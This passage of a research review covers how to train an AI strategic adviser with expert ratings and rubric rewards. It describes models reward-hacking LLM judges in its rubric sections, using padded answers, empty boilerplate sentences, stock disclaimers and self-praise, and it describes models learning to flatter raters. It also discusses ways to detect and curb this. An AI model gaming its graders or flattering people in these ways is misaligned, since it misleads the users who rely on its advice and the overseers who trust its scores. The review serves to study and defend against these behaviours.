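Scientific peer review offers plenty of evidence about how experts judge long, complicated documents. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Of the 70 results they collected, 26 used kappa to measure agreement between reviewers, and these averaged 0.17 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). The other 44 used correlation measures and averaged 0.34. Larger studies found less agreement, which Bornmann and colleagues took as a sign that small studies with poor agreement often go unpublished. They found no significant difference between disciplines. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026),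 in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, found even lower agreement (a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05) in panels that included 48 journal gatekeepers (see "Records of past choices and simulated contests").

Professionals who grade AI advice in law and finance appear to agree much more, though on a more limited question. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of experts grade AI answers to 101 tasks on one narrow criterion at a time, using the lists of criteria that the next section covers, and found a kappa of 0.59. An independent expert accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria as valid. But the experts didn't decide which answer was better, so neither result shows that two lawyers would choose the same advice.

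HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, also asks physicians to judge single criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. The physicians marked a criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65 percent of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

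GDPval comes closest to the comparisons a strategic adviser would need, because its experts judged whole pieces of work. To measure agreement between experts, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as a win (1), a tie (0.5) or a loss (0) and subtracted the average gap between two experts' scores from 1. Agreement was 70.8 percent, compared with the 50 percent that coin tosses would give. An AI grader that the team trained had 65.7 percent agreement with the experts, nearly as high as their agreement with each other. It did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models. The grader ran on GPT-5, and models often favor their own responses.

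Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. HealthBench physicians also agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. This is a problem for GRPO because many memos in a group will be close in quality, and experts agree least about those.

Replacing a few eccentric raters probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much. In the HealthBench data, differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer should therefore give raters all the facts the board has, although gaps in the information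 explained only about 3 percent of the disagreement.

### What averaging can and can't fix

A developer can also ask several experts to rate each memo and average their scores. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rater:

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters, and r is the share of the variation in one rater's scores that reflects differences other raters also see. Kappa is a different statistic from r, so 0.17 is only an illustrative value for r, though a realistic one. The review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-rater reliabilities of 0.19 for proposals in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 in medical research, though another study found 0.80.

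| Raters per memo | Reliability if r = 0.17 | Reliability if r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

A reliability of 0.80 means that if a second panel of 20 similar experts rated the same memos, its average scores would correlate at about 0.80 with the first panel's. That is good consistency, but comparing one pair of memos would take at least 20 hours of expert time if each expert took as long as in GDPval. Training may not need so many raters for each pair, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs and random errors partly cancel out across them. Large panels are easier to justify in the final test, where the developer has far fewer memos and needs to trust each score.

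The formula compares one panel with another, not with the truth. A rating has three parts:

rating = quality of the memo + bias that raters share + individual error

Averaging over k raters divides the variance of the last part by k and leaves the other two unchanged. Those two count as reliable variance in the formula, so a stronger shared bias raises the reliability it gives.

Suppose the correlation between two raters' scores, r, is 0.17, and half of the variance they share reflects quality while the other half reflects a taste for confident prose, unrelated to quality. One rater's scores then have a correlation of 0.29 with quality. Averaging 20 raters raises this to 0.63, but adding more raters can't raise it above 0.71. Training can make the result worse than these correlations suggest, because confident prose is easier to produce than sound strategy and the model may improve only the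 prose.

Some disagreement is also useful. Bornmann and colleagues cite the argument that panel members may disagree because they know different things, as a specialist and a generalist would. A developer who hires only experts who think alike will get more consistent ratings but may miss more problems.

### Whether experts are right about the future

To judge the board's memo, an expert has to predict future events, such as whether the flaw will cause an incident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well experts do this by collecting about 29,000 predictions over almost 20 years from 284 experts on politics and economics. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* describes how each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

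According to the summary in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the experts were overconfident, had difficulty beating even simple statistical models, and showed self-serving bias when they reasoned about counterfactuals. That bias is a serious weakness in people who grade strategy, because they have to compare the recommended option with one that nobody will try.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, sums up Tetlock's book by saying that experts are bad forecasters but other people are worse. People often wrongly take Tetlock's work to mean that expertise is worthless, and *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses his data, notes that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. So a developer has good reason to prefer experts to the general public, but less reason to pay for the narrowest specialists, because Tetlock's experts struggled to outperform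 experts from other fields even on their own subjects.

These results come from politics and economics, and experts in some other fields do much better. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors people make, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled decisions in settings such as firefighting, held opposite views of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the second condition depends on the first, because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

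A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Poker players often lose with good hands, but the best moves reliably improve their chances, and players can learn those moves over thousands of hands. Luck alone therefore doesn't rule out good strategic intuition. The larger obstacle is that strategists rarely get enough practice with feedback.

A banker, for example, may work on dozens of mergers and learn within months whether each deal closed. It may take years to find out whether a merger was a good idea, and by then the banker is working on something else. So the banker's intuition is more trustworthy about closing deals than about choosing them. The board's release decision meets both conditions less well, because few companies have faced anything like it and the technology changes from one case to the next.

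Expert intuition is more reliable for some parts of the decision. A lawyer who has handled many late deliveries has probably learned how customers react, and a test engineer may have seen which flaws cause trouble after release. The developer could ask each of them to rate only the part of the memo they know. But no one has had enough practice to judge the overall recommendation by intuition. The developer also can't rely on the most confident experts, since Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

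### Persuasion, length and flattery

Ratings become even less trustworthy when the model being trained learns to influence the raters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI models persuade people in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI model or a human.

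The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for success. They moved participants' opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further. Many of the debaters then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points.

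The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with only 75 percent for the number of accurate claims.

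Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. If experts reward memos that give them this feeling, a policy can get more reward by adding unchecked claims.

This is only indirect evidence about expert ratings, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion among online survey participants, not grades from professionals with an hour to read and a file of documents to check. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points). The AI's influence also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so a rating given right after reading may measure a memo's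 influence at its strongest.

Longer answers have room for more claims, so a preference for length is hard to separate from a preference for apparent thoroughness. Using rubrics instead of overall ratings doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) linked gains in rubric scores to longer answers filled with claims, which judges without the rubric liked less (see "Rubric grading and how models game it").

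Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it depends on who is reading. Gong and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that reinforcement learning from human preferences pushes models toward agreeable, lenient assessments. A model with that tendency would be a poor adviser to a board, which most needs advice when its plan is bad.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model can learn to favor agreement with raters even if no rater intends it. Suppose two memos are equally good and raters choose the one that matches their own opinion 60 percent of the time. If the prompt reveals that opinion, the reward model learns to score the matching memo about 0.4 points higher. When a group of memos differs in little else, GRPO's scaling turns this slight preference into a full-sized update toward agreement.

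The risk of teaching the policy to flatter is greatest when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the responses. A director who writes "I'm leaning toward release" and then grades the memo gives the policy both the opinion and the reward for repeating it. Independent experts are safer because the prompt doesn't contain their opinions, but the policy can still learn to flatter views that are common in their profession. A developer can test whether the policy flatters the director by giving it the same case twice and changing only the director's stated preference. If the recommendation changes too, the policy is responding to that preference instead of the facts.

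### Getting better ratings

Blinding, which hides the author from the rater, is the simplest safeguard, but it is hard to do completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files, but raters could still recognize some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A developer could also put every memo into the same template with the same word limit. This would also reduce the advantage of length, though a strict limit might penalize a decision that needs a long explanation.

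Blinding can reduce favoritism, but Bornmann and colleagues found no significant connection between double-blind review and agreement among reviewers. One possible reason is that in about a quarter to a third of cases, reviewers can tell who wrote the manuscript anyway.

Written reasons help the developer see what the experts reacted to. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted their raters' explanations, they found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while three rival models lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. A developer training a strategic adviser could set aside comparisons where the only stated reason was presentation. Someone else could check the memo's facts before the expert reads it, so that false claims earn no credit. But people don't always know what swayed them, so their reasons are limited evidence. Experts may also miss the same flaws, however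 carefully they explain their ratings, and a policy's errors can then concentrate where they aren't looking (see "Training on advice that graders cannot judge").

The developer can also choose raters by their results rather than their credentials. More experience may not make raters more consistent. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the factors it studied, which included reviewers' experience and expertise, had only small effects on agreement.

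Forecasting records test a rater's judgment more directly. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about world events less than a year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, as AI Impacts recounts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Putting the top 2 percent of its first-year forecasters into elite teams made the project's forecasts more accurate, as did training in probability and teamwork.

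A developer training an AI strategic adviser could ask candidate raters for probabilities on questions about their own industry, such as whether a rival will release a product within three months. After a year or so, the developer could give more weight to the raters whose forecasts scored best. This might reduce a shared bias that averaging the ratings would leave in place. If most experts are overconfident and like overconfident memos, for example, the best-calibrated raters may be less impressed by them. But the questions have to resolve soon enough to score, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a rater judges events ten years away.

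## Rubric grading and how models game it

In reinforcement learning, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge checks each response against it. Experts can put their knowledge into the criteria once, and the judge can then grade thousands of memos that no expert has time to read. But the rubric is still only a proxy for the quality of the advice, so a policy can learn to meet the criteria, or merely appear to, without giving better advice.

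### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method to train a model on medical and science questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, usually after reading a reference answer, and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The team wanted the rubrics to reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality and give more weight to the most important criteria. They also wanted a grader to be able to check each criterion without outside knowledge.

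The team tried two ways of turning the judge's verdicts into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and software takes a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake. RLVR is the special case where the rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it.

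In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. This method did better overall in the experiments, perhaps because fixed weights work poorly for some prompts. Explicit aggregation is easier to inspect, since a developer can see which criteria contributed to the reward.

A rubric for the board's decision about its flawed AI model might look like this.

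| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the flaw and estimates the chance of a serious incident | Essential | 1.0 |
| Compares release and delay with at least one other option | Important | 0.7 |
| Names new evidence that would reverse the recommendation | Important | 0.7 |
| Puts the recommendation in the first paragraph | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids presenting guesses about the rival as facts | Pitfall | 0.9 |

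The weights add up to 3.6. A memo that meets every criterion except the one about reversing the recommendation scores 2.9/3.6, or 0.81. The policy could then add the sentence "We would revisit this recommendation if circumstances changed materially." This gives the board no specific evidence to watch for, but if the judge accepts it as meeting the criterion, the reward rises to 1.0.

GRPO then magnifies the mistake. If the other fifteen memos in a group of sixteen still score 0.81, the memo with the empty sentence gets an advantage of 3.9, and the update makes such sentences more common. The sentence fits almost any memo, so the policy can soon get the same credit on every prompt with a similar criterion.

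### What rubrics add in medicine

Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of training on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 of the benchmark's prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct score from the judge, no rubric | 23.9 |
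| Score from the judge after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9 |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8 |

Rubrics from reference answers raised the score 12 points above direct scoring. But showing the judge a reference answer raised it by almost 8, so much of the benefit could come from the reference instead of the rubric. The team describes even the rubrics without references as significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, though the difference is only 0.3 points. The model's rubrics did about as well as the human ones when it had a good answer to work from, but good answers are scarce in strategy.

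Rubrics also have to fit the prompt. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts because it missed what each question required. In a separate test, judge models had to score a good medical answer above a deliberately damaged version of it. Having the rubric helped judges of every size, especially the smallest.

These scores have a weakness. HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics, so the training gave the models practice on the same kind of test. The main experiments also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to grade both the training responses and the test, so a model that had learned to fool GPT-4o-mini would have scored well on both.

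### When the judge gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested whether policies learn to fool such a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One run in each field used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs much more to run. Every other setting was the same.

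A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on the training. Before training, the team compared possible judges with the panel's majority vote on responses to 2,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of all criteria on which each judge accepted what the panel rejected, or rejected what the panel accepted.

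| Judge | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The weaker judges erred mainly by accepting too much. This is more dangerous than rejecting too much, because a policy can earn reward by producing more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

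To see how much of the policy's apparent progress came from such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. They then asked how many of these the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly accepted criteria)

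If the training judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40 percent. Requiring unanimous rejection makes this a cautious estimate.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, almost two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for things the panel agreed it hadn't done. The training reward rose throughout, but the panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 midway through training, then fell to 0.36. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 percentage points in policies two and four times as large, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest model.

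The rate measures only new credit, so its rise is harder to interpret. As a policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's random mistakes will make up a larger share of that new credit. The fall in the panel's score is therefore a clearer sign of harm. The weak-judge policy's HealthBench score also fell, from a peak of 0.293 to 0.277, while the strong-judge policy finished at 0.316.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as much as the panel's members did, so some of its 15 to 21 percent may be disagreement between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less than any of them did.

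Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three types of failure. The examples from the board memo are hypothetical.

| Type of failure | Share | Example from the board memo |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The memo describes the flaw but doesn't estimate the chance of an incident |
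| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The memo reports the test results, and the judge infers that worse results would change the recommendation |
| The judge matches the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The memo discusses other options in general, but never compares one with release and delay |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The most common error, at 32.9 percent, was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A developer could avoid many such errors by splitting the criterion about the flaw into two, one requiring a description and the other a probability.

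### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the same model before that training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

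The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It covered more of the rubric's criteria but also contained more false claims.

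The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. The team sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, which a policy can achieve by adding the same sentence to every answer.

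Rubrics tend to reward what an answer includes because it is easy to list what it should contain and nearly impossible to list every way it could mislead. In the rubric for the board memo, only the pitfall item, with 25 percent of the weight, rewards leaving something out. A model could raise its score by adding options, risks and conditions until the directors could no longer tell which ones mattered.

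This evidence is strong but has limits. No people took part in the comparison, and the judges had instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is sensible in medicine, but it made the judges stricter about length than an ordinary reader might be. The team didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics, so the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer answers is a correlation. The loss was also much smaller in science, where the strong judge's overall rating fell by 0.31 points.

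The result casts doubt on HealthBench scores as a measure of progress. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's rubric score rose by almost half, but its overall rating from judges without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The gains Gunjal and colleagues reported may therefore overstate how much their models improved.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases, so researchers can't easily tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding biases of their own. One judge scored each response as usual. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, such as certain words, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The team could then track the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

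They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four such biases, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. For each run, they also measured how strongly the feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in good responses divided by the odds of finding it in poor ones. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

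| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medicine | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Medicine | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medicine | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies were slower to exploit features that were more common in poor responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training already makes features that accompany good work more common, so the policy has more chances to receive the bonus for them. Six runs with one small model can't establish this firmly, but they suggest watching for the same problem with features that often appear in good strategic memos, such as probabilities and a section on risks. If the judge gives too much credit for these, the policy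 will probably learn to exploit them early, and its memos will look more professional while the advice in them gets worse.

The policies also lost some skill when they exploited the bias. Training in medicine without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This kind of damage can go undetected on a general test. On the Arena-Hard conversation test, the policy that learned self-praise during instruction-following training scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias.

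### Noticing the problem during training

The most direct safeguard is to have a separate, stronger judge grade a sample of responses at regular intervals. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant difference between the judges is less worrying, because one may be stricter. Stronger judges cost too much to use on every response. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports using its stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The stronger judge's scores must also be kept out of the reward, or the policy will learn to exploit that judge too (see "Combining the signals and testing the result").

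Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes ten responses to a test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. Software then calculates how likely the policy would be to write those same words with and without the rubric in view:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

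The gap is normally negative, since the policy is more likely to write these responses when it can see the rubric. If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write responses that meet the rubric without seeing it.

In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then stalled or reversed. The training reward kept rising until near the end, so it did not show that the panel's score had peaked.

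The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, however, because it measures how well the policy has learned to write what the rubric rewards. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model.

Developers can also look for suspicious patterns in the responses themselves. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares responses from early and late in training, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and writes code to test that guess. The agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of when hacking began differed from the team's by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each stage separately missed the hacking in three runs. Comparing responses makes sense for advice, because a stock sentence about changing circumstances looks suspicious only when it appears in every memo.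 But each run had only one bias, which the team had planted, while real judges have several unintended ones.

### Making rubrics harder to game

If a policy learns stock phrases because the same criteria reward them at every training step, a developer can remove a random share of each prompt's criteria each time, a method Yang, Guo and colleagues call rubric dropout. The software always keeps at least three criteria and calculates the reward from those that remain. It scores all the responses in a group on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

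The team trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters). "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
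| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score each policy reached but reduced the decline afterward, so it is mainly useful when training runs too long. Stopping at the right time matters more, since a developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would score 67.5 on science, ten points higher than the late score with dropout.

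The medical gains are also uncertain because the team ran most settings only once. When they repeated the 50 percent setting on a medium-sized model, one run scored 26.2 and the other scored 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing.

The share of criteria removed also matters. Removing 60 percent lowered the late medical score to 27.7, presumably because too few remained to cover the important parts of an answer. Another method, which gives extra weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, scored even lower at 27.0, perhaps because it puts the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

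Rubrics often include criteria that mean the same thing in different words, so when dropout removes one, another can keep rewarding the same trick. If two criteria overlap completely and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 percent of the time. The team therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing them together. This added between 0.8 and 2.8 points in its main comparisons, but in the one setting with repeated runs, ordinary dropout did better in the first pair.

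Even with dropout, minor virtues can make up for a serious fault in a weighted average. A board memo that omits the flaw can still score 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by giving a response no reward if it fails any essential criterion. Where a criterion has a definite answer, they also have a language model extract the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, then use a program to compare the two. For the memo, this could check a delivery date against a contract or a failure rate against the test report.

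The Huawei team tested the full method on questions about images, where it beat ordinary RLVR by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks. These tasks had many more checkable parts than a strategy memo does. The strict rule also means that, in GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which all sixteen memos fail an essential criterion.

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with several language-model agents.

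1. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but is nevertheless bad.
2. The usual judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a second judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. A repair agent rewrites the rubric so that the response loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the other valid criteria survive.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the response got full marks until the repair added a check on the location.

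The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics straight from a language model and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a bad response, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent, perhaps because some of the defects weren't real.

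Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. The advantage remained after corrections for length and style, which suggests the policies padded their responses less, but the team didn't measure hacking directly. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, and the second judge's mistakes can end up in the repaired criteria.

For strategic advice, that second judge is the main limitation. Suppose the attacker writes a memo that recommends release because the chance of an incident is only 10 percent, but doesn't say how bad the incident would be. A capable judge would probably notice, and the repair agent could require memos to estimate the damage. But if the memo gives a rare disaster slightly too little weight, a judge that makes the same mistake won't find anything to repair.

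### What a rubric can grade in strategic advice

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a good rubric as an organized set of explicit criteria that a grader can tell apart and check independently. Several parts of a strategy memo can be graded this way, though each criterion leaves something out.

| Part of the memo | Criterion a judge could check | What remains unchecked |
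|---|---|---|
| Facts | The figures match the test report and contracts | Whether the memo uses the most relevant facts |
| Alternatives | The memo compares release and delay with a limited release | Whether a better option is missing |
| Predictions | The memo gives a probability of a serious incident | Whether the probability is accurate |
| Conditions for reversal | The memo names a test result and a date that would change the recommendation | Whether that result is the right threshold |
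| Weighing | The memo explains how it balances users' safety against the company's survival | Whether the balance is right |

Training on the middle column could still be worthwhile. A director can argue with a stated probability or threshold, but it is difficult to argue with a memo that offers only a confident tone. But training may not be the best way to get these features. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the base model's instructions, its medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel, twice the weak-judge policy's best score without the rubric. A developer could similarly instruct the adviser to compare a third option and name the evidence that would change its recommendation, and use training only for what instructions can't achieve.

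Weighing is harder to grade because it depends on how all the parts of the memo fit together. Suppose two memos contain the same facts, options and probabilities and meet all five criteria, but one recommends release and the other delay. Both score 1.0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, even though one recommendation may be much better.

A developer could add the criterion "recommends delay", but then the rubric writer has already decided the case. In medicine, this is often reasonable because a physician can supply a reference answer backed by good evidence. For the board's decision, the reference would be one expert's opinion, and the policy would learn to reproduce it. Implicit aggregation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the judge weighs the whole memo and the reward then depends on the judge's own strategic judgment, which nobody has verified.

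A developer can still test whether the policy's recommendation responds to the facts, much like the earlier test for flattery. One version of the case could give a 1 percent chance of a serious incident and the other a 30 percent chance. If the recommendation moves toward release as the danger grows, a program can detect the error without knowing the right answer to either case. The test would catch an adviser that ignores the risk, but it wouldn't show how high the risk has to be before the board should delay.

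## Rewarding forecasts once events resolve

A rubric can't show whether the probabilities in the board memo are accurate, but a developer can check some of them later, such as the chance that the rival releases its model within three months. The developer can then reward each forecast by comparing it with the outcome. Because luck affects any single outcome, the developer needs many questions and a scoring rule that allows for chance.

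### Why honest probabilities score best

Most developers use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is usually the negative of the score. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline.

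If the true chance of the event is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the event's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can reduce. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so exaggerating and hedging both make the average score worse. The table shows this for a true chance of 0.6.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
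|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

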